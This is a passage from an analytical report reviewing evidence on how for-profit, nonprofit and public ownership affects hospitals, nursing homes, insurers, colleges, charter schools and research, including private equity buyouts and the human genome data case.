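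### Nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit

Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) found a more reassuring result for a different kind of change. They compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not, matched on size, teaching status and region. The comparison covered the two years before and the two years after each conversion (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds*). Total profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 points at the others. They detected no change in mortality, in how often hospitals gave recommended treatments, or in the share of patients who were poor or from minority groups. Jha told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that for-profit or nonprofit status "is a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

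The study is weaker evidence about poor patients than about deaths. As The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* points out, the study used Medicare records, so its "poor" patients were people on Medicare who also qualified for Medicaid. It could not show whether hospitals turned away younger Medicaid patients or people without insurance, and it had no reliable measure of free care.

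Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, found more deaths after hospitals became for-profit. They followed older Medicare patients from 1984 to 1995 and counted deaths up to a year after admission, because they expected for-profit owners to save on care whose effects appear only after the patient has gone home.

Of patients admitted one or two years before their hospital became for-profit, 26.6 percent died within a year, compared with 38.7 percent of those admitted one or two years afterward. After adjustment for patients' health and other factors, the rise was about 9 percentage points compared with patients admitted at least five years before conversion. There was no sign that mortality was rising before the conversions. Nor was there any sign of a rise after for-profit hospitals became nonprofit or government-owned,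 which makes it less likely that the disruption of a new owner was the whole cause. Staffing and pay fell after for-profit conversions and then partly recovered, much as mortality rose and then fell. Three or more years after conversion, mortality was back to its old level in the main analysis but still 5 percentage points higher in another version.

The 9-point rise is based on about 200 admissions one to two years after conversion, so the estimate could easily be much too large. Sloan's own analysis of a separate national sample found no change in deaths during the hospital stay after hospitals became for-profit, but pneumonia complications rose.

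#### Using state laws to deal with prior trouble

Herpfer and colleagues used an instrumental variable to try to remove the effect of prior trouble. About half of the states have passed laws that make it harder for a nonprofit hospital to become for-profit, for example by requiring the state attorney general's approval. The researchers scored each state from 0 to 3 on how many such hurdles it had in each year from 1990. Hospitals in states with higher scores were less likely to convert. State laws do not depend on whether a particular hospital is in trouble, so differences in conduct that follow changes in the laws are better evidence about the effect of conversion itself.

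One study covers 5,064 hospitals, of which 509 became for-profit between 1991 and 2019. About a quarter of those had been government hospitals. After conversion, hospitals spent less on emergency care, treated fewer Medicaid patients and had fewer intensive-care beds for nonsurgical patients but more for surgical patients, who tend to be profitable. Nonprofit hospitals nearby then saw more emergency patients. Conversion had no detectable effect on local death rates. The converted hospitals' total profits did not rise significantly, because they lost tax exemptions, donations and grants.

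The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Herpfer and colleagues report that emergency spending fell by $55,000 per bed for each one-standard-deviation increase in the likelihood of being for-profit, but the average hospital spent only about $40,000 per bed. One standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable like for-profit status is at most half the distance from "no" to "yes", so a full conversion would lower spending by at least $110,000 per bed, which is impossible for most hospitals. The researchers suggest that the laws mainly affected hospitals in severe financial trouble, where conversion may have had larger effects, but that cannot explain a cut larger than the budget.

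One of the three hurdles requires state permission for large investments as well as for major changes of ownership. Because it affects investment by hospitals that never convert, it could change their services directly and make the instrument less reliable.

One proposed explanation for the service cuts after conversion is the loss of tax exemption. To be exempt from federal tax, a nonprofit hospital has to meet conditions such as running an emergency room open to everyone and accepting Medicaid patients. The services that hospitals cut after conversion are largely the ones these conditions cover, so nonprofit hospitals may provide them partly to keep their exemption rather than out of devotion to a mission. In a smaller sample, conversion also raised the chance of having a director with a business or law degree by 27 percentage points and lowered the chance of having a doctor on the board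 by 37.5 points.

### Why the hospital studies disagree

| Change of owner | Finances | Poor patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public to private, 2000–2018 (Duggan and colleagues) | Revenue per patient up 6 percent | Medicaid admissions down about 15 percent | Up |
| Nonprofit to for-profit, 2003–2010 (Joynt, Orav and Jha) | Margins up 2.2 points, against 0.4 at controls | No change in the share of Medicare patients who were poor | No detected change |
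| Public or nonprofit to for-profit, 1984–1995 (Picone and colleagues) | Margins up 6 points | Not studied | Up for about two years |
| Public or nonprofit to for-profit, 1991–2019 (Herpfer and colleagues) | No significant change in total profit | Fewer Medicaid patients | No detected change in the area |

The studies of poor patients are the easiest to reconcile. Joynt and colleagues looked only at Medicare patients, and the privatized public hospitals did not significantly reduce Medicare admissions either. Those hospitals cut Medicaid admissions, which Joynt and colleagues could not observe. Herpfer and colleagues could observe Medicaid admissions and found a decline.

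The results on deaths are harder to reconcile, because the extra deaths after privatization included people on Medicare. One explanation is that giving up public control is a bigger change than converting from nonprofit to for-profit, because the hospital loses the county's financial support and is no longer under county pressure to admit everyone. Duggan's earlier California study fits this explanation, since only the public hospitals did not respond to the new money. So does the finding that nonprofit buyers also admitted fewer Medicaid patients.

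Statistical power may also matter. A typical privatized hospital admitted roughly 1,400 Medicare patients a year. Even if all 3.6 extra deaths per hospital were among them, the death rate would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A study of 237 conversions over a few years could miss an effect that small.

Timing might explain why the older and newer conversion studies found different results. Between the two periods, Medicare began publishing quality figures for individual hospitals, which made it harder for a new owner to cut care unnoticed. This would fit the theory that for-profit owners do most harm where buyers cannot check quality. But the older result rests on few patients, so the difference may be due to chance.

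### Insurers that became for-profit companies

Health insurers provide another test, one that quality differences complicate less because the main outcome is price. Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans began as nonprofits and often dominated their state's insurance market. Several converted to for-profit companies from the 1990s on. In *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, Dafny (2019) studied conversions in 28 local markets across 11 states.

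The converting plan's premiums rose by roughly 13 percent where it had a large market share. Rival insurers in those markets raised their premiums too, which suggests that the nonprofit plan had been holding prices down for everyone. Medicaid enrollment also rose there, probably because some workers lost or gave up employer coverage.

Dafny concluded that for-profit insurers are more likely than nonprofits to use their market power. The finding is good evidence that legal form affected prices, because the company, its customers and its market position otherwise stayed much the same. But a higher price doesn't prove worse conduct in every respect. A nonprofit that keeps its prices low has less money for other purposes, and the states that approved these conversions often required the proceeds to go to new charitable foundations.

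### How private equity funds make money from care

So far, "for-profit" has covered owners ranging from a family with one nursing home to a listed company with hundreds. Private equity firms use money from investors such as pension funds, usually along with a lot of debt, to buy companies that they plan to sell within several years. They have bought hospitals, nursing homes, clinics and colleges.

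The debt magnifies both gains and losses. Suppose a fund buys ten nursing homes for $100 million. It puts in $30 million and borrows the other $70 million, which the homes have to repay. If the homes sell for $120 million five years later, the fund has $50 million left after the loan is repaid, a gain of two-thirds. An owner who paid the full price in cash would gain only a fifth. If the homes sell for $80 million, the fund loses two-thirds of its money. It can't lose more than its $30 million, however badly things go for the homes, their lenders or their residents.

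The homes pay the interest out of their income. At 8 percent, the loan costs $5.6 million a year, or about $15 per resident per day. At $25 an hour, that would pay for 37 minutes of nursing care, more than the gap of about 25 minutes between the average nonprofit and for-profit home. A home with a large loan must pay the interest even in a bad year, when an owner without debt could accept a lower profit.

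The planned resale gives the fund a strong reason to cut costs early. Buyers often price a business at a multiple of its yearly earnings. At eight times earnings, a cut that saves $1 million a year adds $8 million to the resale price. In this example, the fund could save $1 million a year by cutting less than seven minutes of nursing per resident per day. If the harm to residents takes years to damage the homes' reputation, the next owner bears most of the loss. A careful buyer would pay less for homes with poor care, but buyers may find quality nearly as hard to judge as residents' families do.

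#### Payments to related firms

A fund can also take money out of the homes before it sells them. It may charge them a yearly fee for monitoring their management, or sell their buildings to a property company, after which the homes pay rent on them. If the same people own the property company, they can set the rent as they please.

Suppose a fair rent for a nursing home is $600,000 a year and the owner's property company charges it $1 million. The home's accounts show $400,000 less profit, but the owner's total income is the same. The owner can then argue that Medicaid pays too little, and a resident who sues the home may find it has few assets to pay damages.

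Gandhi and Olenski (2024), in *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care*, used detailed accounts from Illinois to examine how nursing homes' costs changed when they began to buy from firms with the same owner. Rents and management fees rose well above what the homes had been paying. They estimated that 63 percent of nursing home profits in 2019 were hidden in such payments. The practice was widespread among for-profit owners, so it is not specific to private equity. It also makes comparisons of reported profit unreliable, including those that show low margins at for-profit nursing homes.

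A nonprofit's managers could get around the non-distribution constraint by having the nonprofit overpay a firm they own for services. American tax law penalizes such overpayments, but only if they are detected.

### What happened after funds bought nursing homes

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) is the leading study of nursing homes. It combined a before-and-after comparison with the distance method, which helped correct for changes in who moved in.

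Nursing homes admitted healthier patients after a private equity fund bought them, which would have made their care look better than it was. Among short-stay Medicare patients whose choice of home depended on distance, going to a home owned by private equity raised the chance of dying by 11 percent. An earlier version of the paper put the total at about 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell, and patients' mobility got worse.

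After the purchase, a larger share of the homes' spending also went on monitoring fees, interest and rent, consistent with the business model. The study can't show how much of the harm came from each of these steps, because they usually happened together. It describes the overall effects as nuanced.

In Ohio, Huang and Bowblis found that private equity ownership did not lower nursing home quality, at least over the few years they could observe. *Private equity ownership and nursing home quality* compared long-stay residents of private equity-owned homes with residents of other for-profit homes from 2005 to 2010. It also used distance to account for residents' choice of home.

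The two studies may both be right, because they covered different residents. A missed infection can quickly kill a short-stay patient, while the effects of thinner staffing on long-stay residents may take longer to appear. But in a national study of long-stay residents (Braun et al., 2021), those in homes owned by private equity had about 11 percent more emergency visits for conditions that good routine care can often manage than residents of other for-profit homes. Ohio may have been unusual, or its funds may have behaved better than most. One state over six years also provides few separate deals to study, since a single fund often buys many homes at once.

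### What happened after funds bought hospitals

Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity bought with 259 similar hospitals, using Medicare records of nearly 5 million stays. After the purchase, serious complications that patients acquired in the hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by 25 percent compared with the other hospitals, or about 4.6 extra complications per 10,000 stays. Health Justice Monitor's *Private Equity Hospital Purchase Raises Risks for Patients* gives fewer employees as the likely cause.

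Deaths in the hospital fell slightly over the same period, probably because the hospitals were treating somewhat younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere. If so, complications rose even though the patients were at lower risk, which makes the rise more worrying. Complications are also a better test of staffing than deaths, because nurses can prevent many falls and infections, while most deaths depend mainly on the patient's illness.

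A later study, of emergency departments, did find more deaths. Applied Radiology's *Study Links Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions to Higher Emergency Department Mortality* (2025) describes an analysis of more than a million emergency visits by Medicare patients to 49 hospitals that private equity had bought. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan outlet, reports the paper's finding that mortality rose by 13 percent compared with 293 other hospitals, or seven deaths per 10,000 visits (61 instead of roughly 54). The acquired hospitals also made deep cuts in emergency staff and pay.

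Earlier financial trouble is a less likely explanation here than in studies of nonprofits that converted, because funds tend to buy financially stable hospitals, according to Applied Radiology. The funds may still choose hospitals where they see room to cut, and those hospitals might have cut staff anyway, though a hospital that was doing well would have had less need to.

Borsa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 55 studies of private equity in health care, 47 of them from the United States. Anderson and colleagues summarize the results:

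| Outcome | Studies | Better | No difference or mixed | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' health | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Costs to patients or insurers | 12 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Staffing | 12 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Patient satisfaction | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The review's most consistent findings are higher costs and thinner staffing. Its results for patients' health are close to evenly split, and it came out before the two hospital studies described above. It also counted studies of nursing homes, hospitals and doctors' practices together, although a fund that buys a chain of skin clinics, for example, may raise prices without putting many lives at risk.

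### Whether the investor matters more than the legal form

When a fund buys a nursing home, the legal form usually stays the same. As Herpfer and colleagues point out, most American nursing homes were already for-profit, so studies of these purchases mainly compare ordinary for-profit owners with owners who have a stronger drive for profit. Staffing, fees and deaths still changed after the purchases, and someone who knew only that a home was for-profit would miss this difference.

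The 11 percent rise in deaths at nursing homes that private equity bought is not directly comparable to the 2 percent gap between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals in the pooled American studies. The first figure covers recovering patients in nursing homes, and the second covers hospital patients of many kinds. No study has compared all of these owners on the same patients with an equally strong method. The evidence that investors differ within a legal form is much stronger than the evidence that these differences are larger than those between forms.

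If the resale date caused the harm, conduct should improve once a fund has sold. Richards and Whaley studied the largest private equity purchase of a hospital chain. According to their abstract, reprinted in Lewis's *Caring Efficiently* (2024), the chain admitted more patients through its emergency departments and gave them shorter, less intensive treatment. These changes persisted after the fund sold its stake. The next owners may have found the new methods profitable, or the changes may have been hard to reverse. In either case, the resale date alone cannot explain them, and ordinary shareholders accepted them.

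Legal form still affects which investors can buy an organization. The owner of a for-profit nursing home can sell it to a fund once they agree on a price. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so a fund has to buy its assets or have it convert to a for-profit, and in many states the attorney general or another agency can block the deal. Private equity funded about 20 percent of the hospital conversions that Herpfer and colleagues studied, and conversions were rarer in states with more of these hurdles. Attorneys general have a similar role outside health care, including in OpenAI's change of form.

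Buck (2026), in *Patients as Stakeholders*, proposes a different protection, a legal duty for directors of for-profit hospitals to consider patients as well as shareholders. This duty, which resembles that of a public benefit corporation's directors, might make a board hesitate before closing an emergency room. But a fund that owned the hospital would still choose the directors, and the hospital would still have to pay interest on its debt.

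## Schools and colleges

Much of the quality of education is hard to check. Nursing home residents experience their care directly, but students pay for a college course mainly in the hope of a better job, may not learn for years whether it helped, and seldom buy a second course if the first was bad. American colleges also receive money from federal grants and loans when a student starts, and the amount barely depends on whether the student graduates or finds work. If the student later defaults, taxpayers bear the loss.

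Suppose a for-profit college charges $15,000 a year and has $300,000 to spend. If it spends the money on recruiters, who bring in one student for every $3,000, it gains 100 students and $1.5 million in tuition. If it hires tutors instead, they might persuade 20 students who were about to drop out to stay another year, bringing in $300,000. The tutors may also raise the future pay of everyone they teach, but the college receives none of that money. A nonprofit or public college would bring in the same tuition from each choice, but the people who run it can't keep the surplus for themselves.

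Between 2012 and 2015, under 1 percent of employees at public and nonprofit colleges worked in sales, compared with more than 7 percent at for-profit colleges owned by private equity and 4 percent at other for-profits.

### Earnings and debt after a for-profit college

For-profit colleges enrolled 11.5 percent of American students in 2010–11, but their former students made up 39 percent of the defaulters among borrowers who began repaying in 2012. This doesn't show that the colleges caused the defaults, because their students are more often poor, over 25 or single parents, and such students might struggle to repay wherever they studied.

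Cellini and Turner (2016) dealt with this in *Gainfully Employed?* by linking student records to tax returns. They studied certificate programs, which last from a few months to two years and teach trades such as medical assisting. Their data covered students with federal aid who left between 2006 and 2008, including more than 840,000 from for-profits. They matched each for-profit student with a public college student of the same sex, age group, field and area who had similar earnings beforehand, and compared how the two students' earnings changed.

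| Certificate students | For-profit colleges | Public colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Average tuition | $8,100 | $720 |
| Took out loans | 83 percent | Under 25 percent |
| Average debt | $5,300 | $1,300 |
| Completed the program | 59 percent | 38 percent |
| Change in yearly earnings, matched students | About −$1,075 | +$1,069 |

The for-profit students earned about $2,100 a year less than the students they were matched with. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to have a job, and those with jobs earned about 11 percent less. Without matching, the gap in yearly earnings was $5,555, so differences in who enrolled, what they studied and where they lived accounted for more than three-fifths of it. Such differences could also explain some of the remaining gap, though the two groups' earnings had followed nearly the same path before college.

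The debt gap is weaker evidence about the colleges' conduct than the earnings gap. Taxpayers subsidize public colleges directly, so a for-profit college would have to charge more even if it made no profit. But the subsidy doesn't by itself explain why for-profit students earn less afterward than public college students in the same field and area. Dropouts don't explain it either, since for-profit students were more likely to finish.

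Results also varied among for-profits. Students at chains fell about $2,400 a year behind matched public students, compared with $1,200 for students at independent for-profits, and students at mostly online colleges did worse still. Public students did significantly better in seven of the ten largest for-profit fields, and for-profit students did better only in cosmetology.

Cellini and Turner also compared younger for-profit students with similar people who had not gone to college. The students earned $356 more a year, a difference that could be due to chance. Over 35 working years, at a 5 percent discount rate, that is worth about $5,800 today, while the average loan costs about $7,000 to repay. The average student therefore loses about $1,200, although men did clearly better than women. All these estimates cover only five or six years after college, during and after a severe recession.

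#### What employers think of the degree

Part of the earnings gap may come from employers' opinion of the college. *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market* (Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues, 2016) tested this by sending fictitious résumés to real job openings, with the college on each résumé chosen at random, so differences between the colleges' students can't explain the results. A business degree from an online for-profit drew 22 percent fewer callbacks than one from a public college that admits nearly everyone. For-profit credentials also drew fewer callbacks for health jobs, except where the job required an outside check on quality such as an occupational license.

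The license result fits the theory of contract failure well. An employer who can't judge a nursing course may use the type of college as a guide, but a license makes that guess unnecessary. The experiment measured only whether employers called applicants, so it can't show whether for-profits taught less or merely had a worse reputation. A similar experiment by Darolia and colleagues, limited to credentials below a bachelor's degree, found no penalty for attending a for-profit college.

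#### Using local recessions

*Student Debt and Default* (Armona, Chakrabarti and Lovenheim, 2017) used an instrumental variable that also covers degree programs. More people go to college when local jobs disappear. Suppose two cities lose the same share of their jobs, but half of the first city's colleges were for-profit in 2000 and only a tenth of the second's. More of the first city's new students will end up at for-profits. If student debt and defaults also rise more there, the for-profits are the likely reason.

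At four-year colleges, each additional student at a for-profit college borrowed about $3,400 more than each additional student at a public one and was 11 percentage points more likely to default. At two-year colleges the difference in borrowing was about $6,400. For-profit students were also less likely to have a job and earned less.

The method would fail if recessions sent a different sort of student to for-profits in cities with many of them. Armona and colleagues ran 64 checks on students' backgrounds, the degrees awarded and college spending. Two differences were significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about three. The checks can't rule out unrecorded differences, but they make selection a much less likely explanation.

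These studies all compare for-profits with public colleges, so they can't separate the effect of profit from that of public ownership. A private nonprofit college also depends on tuition and might recruit just as hard.

### Private equity and federal student aid

Private equity purchases allow a comparison among for-profit schools under different owners. Eaton, Howell and Yannelis (2020), in *When Investor Incentives and Consumer Interests Diverge*, studied 88 deals involving 994 schools. After a purchase, tuition and debt per student rose, while graduation rates, loan repayment and graduates' earnings fell.

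In a 2018 draft, Eaton and colleagues found that after private equity funds bought colleges, enrollment grew by almost half and profits tripled, although the schools had fewer teachers and spent less on instruction. Annual tuition rose by about $1,600, close to half of what a community college charged for a year. One fund paid $53 million in 2004 for Florida Career College, which then had 2,500 students. The fund added three campuses and sold its stake for $192 million in 2007. Later that year, federal investigators found employees producing fake high school diplomas for applicants.

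A fund that expands a college may admit weaker students, which would lower graduation rates even if the teaching stayed the same. The researchers therefore looked at students in two-year programs who had enrolled before the sale and still had at least a year to go. Graduation fell more than half as much among these students as it did overall, and loan repayment fell just as much, so the new owners seem to have made the schools worse.

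Schools owned by private equity responded to a 2007 rise in federal student loan limits by raising tuition faster than other for-profits did, although the higher limits didn't make courses better or more expensive to teach. Private equity buyouts also did more damage than purchases by ordinary for-profit chains. As with nursing homes, the type of investor mattered even among schools with the same legal form.

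Private equity funds don't always make things worse for customers. Eaton and colleagues cite studies in which restaurant and retail chains improved under private equity. A diner can judge a meal at once, pays for it personally and can eat elsewhere next week. A student who borrows from the government for a two-year course has few of those safeguards.

### Colleges that became nonprofits

Some for-profit colleges have become nonprofits. Nonprofit status can lower a college's taxes and improve its reputation. It also frees the college from a rule that for-profits must get at least 10 percent of their revenue from sources other than federal student aid.

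*Higher Education* (2020), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers 59 such conversions between January 2011 and August 2020. In nearly all of them, a nonprofit bought the college. GAO had enough information on 57, and in 17 of those the college's former owners or officials also held leading positions in the nonprofit, either before the sale or immediately after it. These 17 colleges received about $1.8 billion of the $2.3 billion in federal aid that went to converted colleges in 2018–19.

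GAO looked closely at five of the 17. At all five, a former part owner of the for-profit college stayed on as president or chief executive of the nonprofit. Each nonprofit paid no money up front and instead owed the price to the seller. Former owners also rented property to two of the colleges and sold services to three.

Owners can also get around the non-distribution constraint by selling a college to a nonprofit at an inflated price. Suppose a college is worth $60 million, but a friendly nonprofit board pays $100 million for it and borrows the whole price from the seller at 6 percent. The college then owes $6 million a year in interest instead of $3.6 million. The extra $2.4 million goes to the former owner every year and comes out of tuition, much of it paid with federal aid. The college records it as a cost, so the nonprofit appears to distribute nothing. The law against overpaying insiders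 helps only if regulators know the college's fair value. In two of eleven applications that disclosed a purchase from insiders, the IRS granted tax exemption without seeing a price or an appraisal.

The colleges' finances looked worse after these sales. All 16 insider conversions with available data passed the Department of Education's test of financial health in the year before the sale, and 15 failed it in the year of the sale. The colleges GAO examined had borrowed to buy mostly things like brand names and relationships with students, which the test does not count.

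The evidence of abuse is only suggestive. GAO picked the five colleges because they looked risky. It did not audit any of them to find out whether insiders had taken too much, and it did not compare students' results before and after conversion. Officials at all five described outside valuations and conflict-of-interest rules, and four said they had since reduced their financial ties to former owners. The Century Foundation's *Dubious Conversions of For-Profit Colleges* went further and called tax-exempt status "wholly inadequate" for judging whether a college really operates as a nonprofit.

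Selling to an independent buyer did not guarantee success either. Of the 40 colleges that converted without insider involvement, 36 were failing the financial test before the sale, and most passed it afterward. But one nonprofit that bought 20 colleges from a collapsing chain eventually closed 17 of them.

Regulators have since tightened their checks. By 2022 the Department of Education had begun reviewing the accounts of newly converted colleges for payments to insiders. In March 2025 the IRS told GAO that it had checked a selection of nonprofits with a for-profit past and found fairly little wrongdoing. GAO objected that the IRS had selected organizations that were once for-profit themselves. The IRS had not looked for existing nonprofits that bought a college from their own insiders, as happened in several of the conversions GAO had found.

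### For-profit and nonprofit charter schools

Charter schools are publicly funded and free to attend, but private boards run them under a contract, the charter, with a public authority. They receive public money for each pupil, so they also have a reason to fill seats. But parents see the school every week, states test the pupils every year, and the authority can refuse to renew the charter.

The legal form of a charter school is often ambiguous. In most states a nonprofit board must hold the charter, but it may hire a for-profit company to run the school. A "for-profit charter school" is usually a school run this way. The company can also own the building and charge the school rent, as the owners of some nursing homes do.

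The best-known national figures come from *As a Matter of Fact* (2023), a study by the Stanford University research center CREDO that compares charter pupils in 31 states with similar pupils in nearby public schools. Charter pupils gained the equivalent of 16 more days of learning a year in reading and 6 in math. According to LA School Report, pupils at charter chains, both nonprofit and for-profit, were 27 days ahead of public school pupils in reading and 23 in math, while those at stand-alone charters were 10 days ahead in reading and 3 behind in math.

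A separate CREDO report is more useful for comparing legal forms directly. It put nonprofit charters 23 days of learning ahead of for-profit charters in math and 6 days ahead in reading, according to the Florida School Boards Association's *New CREDO Report Finds Nonprofit Charter Schools Perform Better for Children*. The association represents districts that compete with charters, but the figures are CREDO's.

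A lead of 23 days is smaller than it sounds. CREDO counts roughly six days for every hundredth of a standard deviation in test scores, so the lead is about 0.04 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to just under the 52nd. *The "Days of Learning" Metric for Education Evaluations* (Camilli, 2025) traces where the measure came from and examines whether it can represent growth within a school year. Because the conversion changes only the units, doubts about it affect how large the gap looks, not which schools did better.

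CREDO's choice of schools matters more. The Network for Public Education, which campaigns against charter schools, objected in *In Fact or Fallacy* (2023) that the 2023 analysis of chains left out some of the largest of those run by for-profit companies, most of them weak performers. If it is right, the 2023 figures for chains overstate how well for-profit management performs.

Florida, where for-profit managers are common, allows a closer comparison. Singleton (2017), in *Putting dollars before scholars?*, combined pupils' test results with the financial audits that all the state's charter schools must file. For-profit schools that belonged to a network were in poorer, more densely populated and more Hispanic areas, so comparing them with other charters could mistake effects of the neighborhood for effects of the manager. Stand-alone for-profits and nonprofits were in similar areas and had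 similar pupils. Among these schools, Singleton's estimates supported parents' and policymakers' worries about for-profit management.

Results from one state may not apply elsewhere. Cowen (2022), in *NEPC Review*, raised this objection to a study of for-profit charters by the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education think tank, and it also applies to the Florida results. No lottery or other outside event decided which charter schools got a for-profit manager, so the evidence here is weaker than the best evidence on colleges.

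### Liberia's experiment with private operators

In 2016 the Liberian government put eight private operators, some for-profit companies and some charities, in charge of 93 public primary schools. The schools stayed free, and the government still supplied the teachers. Because the government chose the schools at random, operators could not pick the best ones, and Romero, Sandefur and Sandholtz (2020), in *Outsourcing Education*, could compare these schools with those that stayed under government management.

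Operators might also have raised their scores by picking the best pupils. To account for this, the researchers sampled pupils from the schools' pre-handover enrollment lists, so a child whom an operator turned away still counted in that school's results.

After one year, pupils in the outsourced schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in English and math, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. But the operators received $50 per pupil on top of the $50 a year that the government spent in ordinary schools. The experiment measured the combined effect of better management and doubled funding, so giving government schools the same money might have produced some of the gain.

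Some operators produced no detectable gain, while others produced about twice the average gain. The experiment can't show whether profit was the reason, because the government randomized which schools it outsourced but not which kind of operator received them. Eight operators are also too few to compare two legal forms.

Some of the operators' methods may have hurt children elsewhere. The largest operator, the for-profit chain Bridge International Academies, could limit class sizes and replace teachers it considered weak under its contract. It moved pupils and teachers out, and other government schools had to take them. If a weak teacher moves from one school to another, scores may rise at the first and fall at the second, so a study of only the first school would show an improvement even if the country gained nothing.

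Removing the pupils resembles what the prison contractor does in Hart and colleagues' model, cutting costs wherever the contract allows it and leaving the damage to others. But this contract permitted the removals outright, so a better one might have prevented them. The removals did not falsely inflate the measured gain, because the sample included the removed pupils.

The gains did not grow much after the first year. In *Beyond Short-term Learning Gains*, Romero and Sandefur (2019) found that the outsourced schools' advantage in English was 0.16 standard deviations after three years, compared with 0.18 after one. Teachers in the outsourced schools hit pupils less often, but more pupils dropped out. Results continued to differ between operators, even though they worked under similar contracts.

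### Paying for enrollment or for results

In education, legal form seems to predict results best where public money comes with few conditions. For-profit colleges, which receive federal aid for almost anyone they enroll, did clearly worse than public ones. Charter schools face yearly tests and can lose their contracts, and the gap between for-profit and nonprofit charters was small. The comparison is rough because the college studies compared for-profits with public colleges, while the charter studies compared them with nonprofits. No study has varied the terms of payment while comparing the same legal forms. The résumé experiment comes closest, since the for-profit penalty disappeared in health jobs that required a license.

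In 2014 the federal government decided to cut off aid to career programs whose graduates had to spend too much of their income on loan payments. The rule covered programs at colleges of every legal form, but of the more than 800 that failed in the first data release, 98 percent were at for-profits. Eaton and colleagues found that share prices of for-profit college companies fell sharply when the government announced plans to link aid to graduates' earnings. Investors evidently thought much of the companies' future profit depended on aid without that condition.

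Cutting off aid could also shut people out of college, but most students at for-profits that the government penalized in the 1990s seem to have had another option, at least where a public college was close and had room. Cellini and Turner cite research finding that enrollment at these for-profits fell and enrollment at nearby public colleges rose by about as much.

Conditions on public money can be hard to maintain. The government repealed the 2014 rule in 2019, according to Third Way's *What Happens to Students When the Federal Government Sanctions Colleges?*, and issued a new version in 2023. In Florida, public support for charter schools has been growing. In October 2025, charter operators told at least 22 school districts they planned to use a new state law to open schools on existing public school campuses from August 2027. One of the operators was a for-profit management company in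 Miami, according to ZNetwork's *How the Charter School Industry's Newest Scheme*, an article hostile to charter schools.

Under a federal budget law of July 2025, a degree program at a college of any legal form can lose access to federal student loans if its graduates typically earn less than people who only finished high school. The test took effect in July 2026, so it is too early to know whether for-profits will teach better or just drop their weakest programs. The law leaves out undergraduate certificates, where Cellini and Turner found that for-profit students fell behind.

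## Research organizations

Patients and students see at least part of the service they receive, but the people who benefit from research often have no contact with the organization that does it, and some of them aren't born yet. They can rarely tell whether it picked questions worth answering, let others use what it learned, or reported unwelcome results honestly. For most research organizations, mission adherence means producing useful knowledge even when that costs money. They might study something nobody will pay for, give away data they could sell, or publish a trial that makes their own product look bad.

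A company would lose money on a discovery that cost $20 million to make and brought in only $10 million in sales, even if it were worth $100 million in total to the people who could use it. A government or charity might still think it worth funding. But scientists at public and nonprofit laboratories depend on papers and grants for their careers, so they may pursue fashionable topics or leave dull results unpublished.

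There are fewer direct comparisons by ownership in research than in health care. Hospitals of every legal form treat heart attacks and bill the same insurer, but companies and universities seldom do the same research. Most of the good studies compare research by who paid for it or who controlled the results, which depends only partly on legal form. This also limits what we can learn from them about AI companies, which are research organizations too.

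### The human genome, released and withheld

The sequencing of the human genome is a rare case of a public project and a company doing the same work at the same time. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded consortium, set out in 1990 to read the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and others formed a company, Celera, to sequence the whole genome within three years.

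The two had very different rules on disclosure. From 1996 the public laboratories had to post each sequence on an open website within 24 hours. Celera published its draft genome in 2001 and let academics use it for noncommercial work. Nobody could pass the data on, and anyone who wanted to build a product had to negotiate a license. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. The public project was expected to sequence all of Celera's genes by 2003, after which the data would be free, but Venter said the companies didn't want to wait.

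Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, asked whether those two years mattered. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were available only from Celera for a time. She compared them with the 2,851 genes that the public project first sequenced in 2001, the year of Celera's draft. She counted later scientific papers on the genes, their known links to traits or diseases, and diagnostic tests on the market.

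| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Public genes from 2001 | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| Some known link to a trait or disease | 40 percent | 56 percent | 13 to 16 points |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0 percent | 5.4 percent | 1.3 to 1.4 points |

Selection inflates the raw gaps. Part of the public effort had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the Huntington's disease gene, which left Celera with less promising ones. Williams measured each gene's promise by the number of papers about it before 2001. Adjusting for this count, and in one version also for the gene's position in the genome, removed more than half of the gap in papers but much less of the gap in known links.

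She had two better ways to deal with the problem. One was to follow the same gene over time, so that its inherent promise could not affect the comparison. The number of papers about a gene rose in the first year after it left Celera's control and stayed at the higher level. If scientists had finished the work earlier and held it back until the restrictions ended, the increase would have been brief.

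The other approach was to look only at Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers about a gene did not predict which year it was sequenced. Scientists soon published about both groups at similar rates, but several years later the genes that Celera held for the extra year still had fewer known links to traits and diseases. The extra year of restricted access seems to have set research on those genes back by about a year, and scientists did not make up the difference afterward.

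Williams estimates the overall loss at 20 to 30 percent. She also calculates from the raw gaps that, without Celera's restrictions, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests, but the adjusted gaps imply roughly 450 to 550 more papers and a little over 20 more tests. Even these figures may overstate the loss to science as a whole, because researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on others instead.

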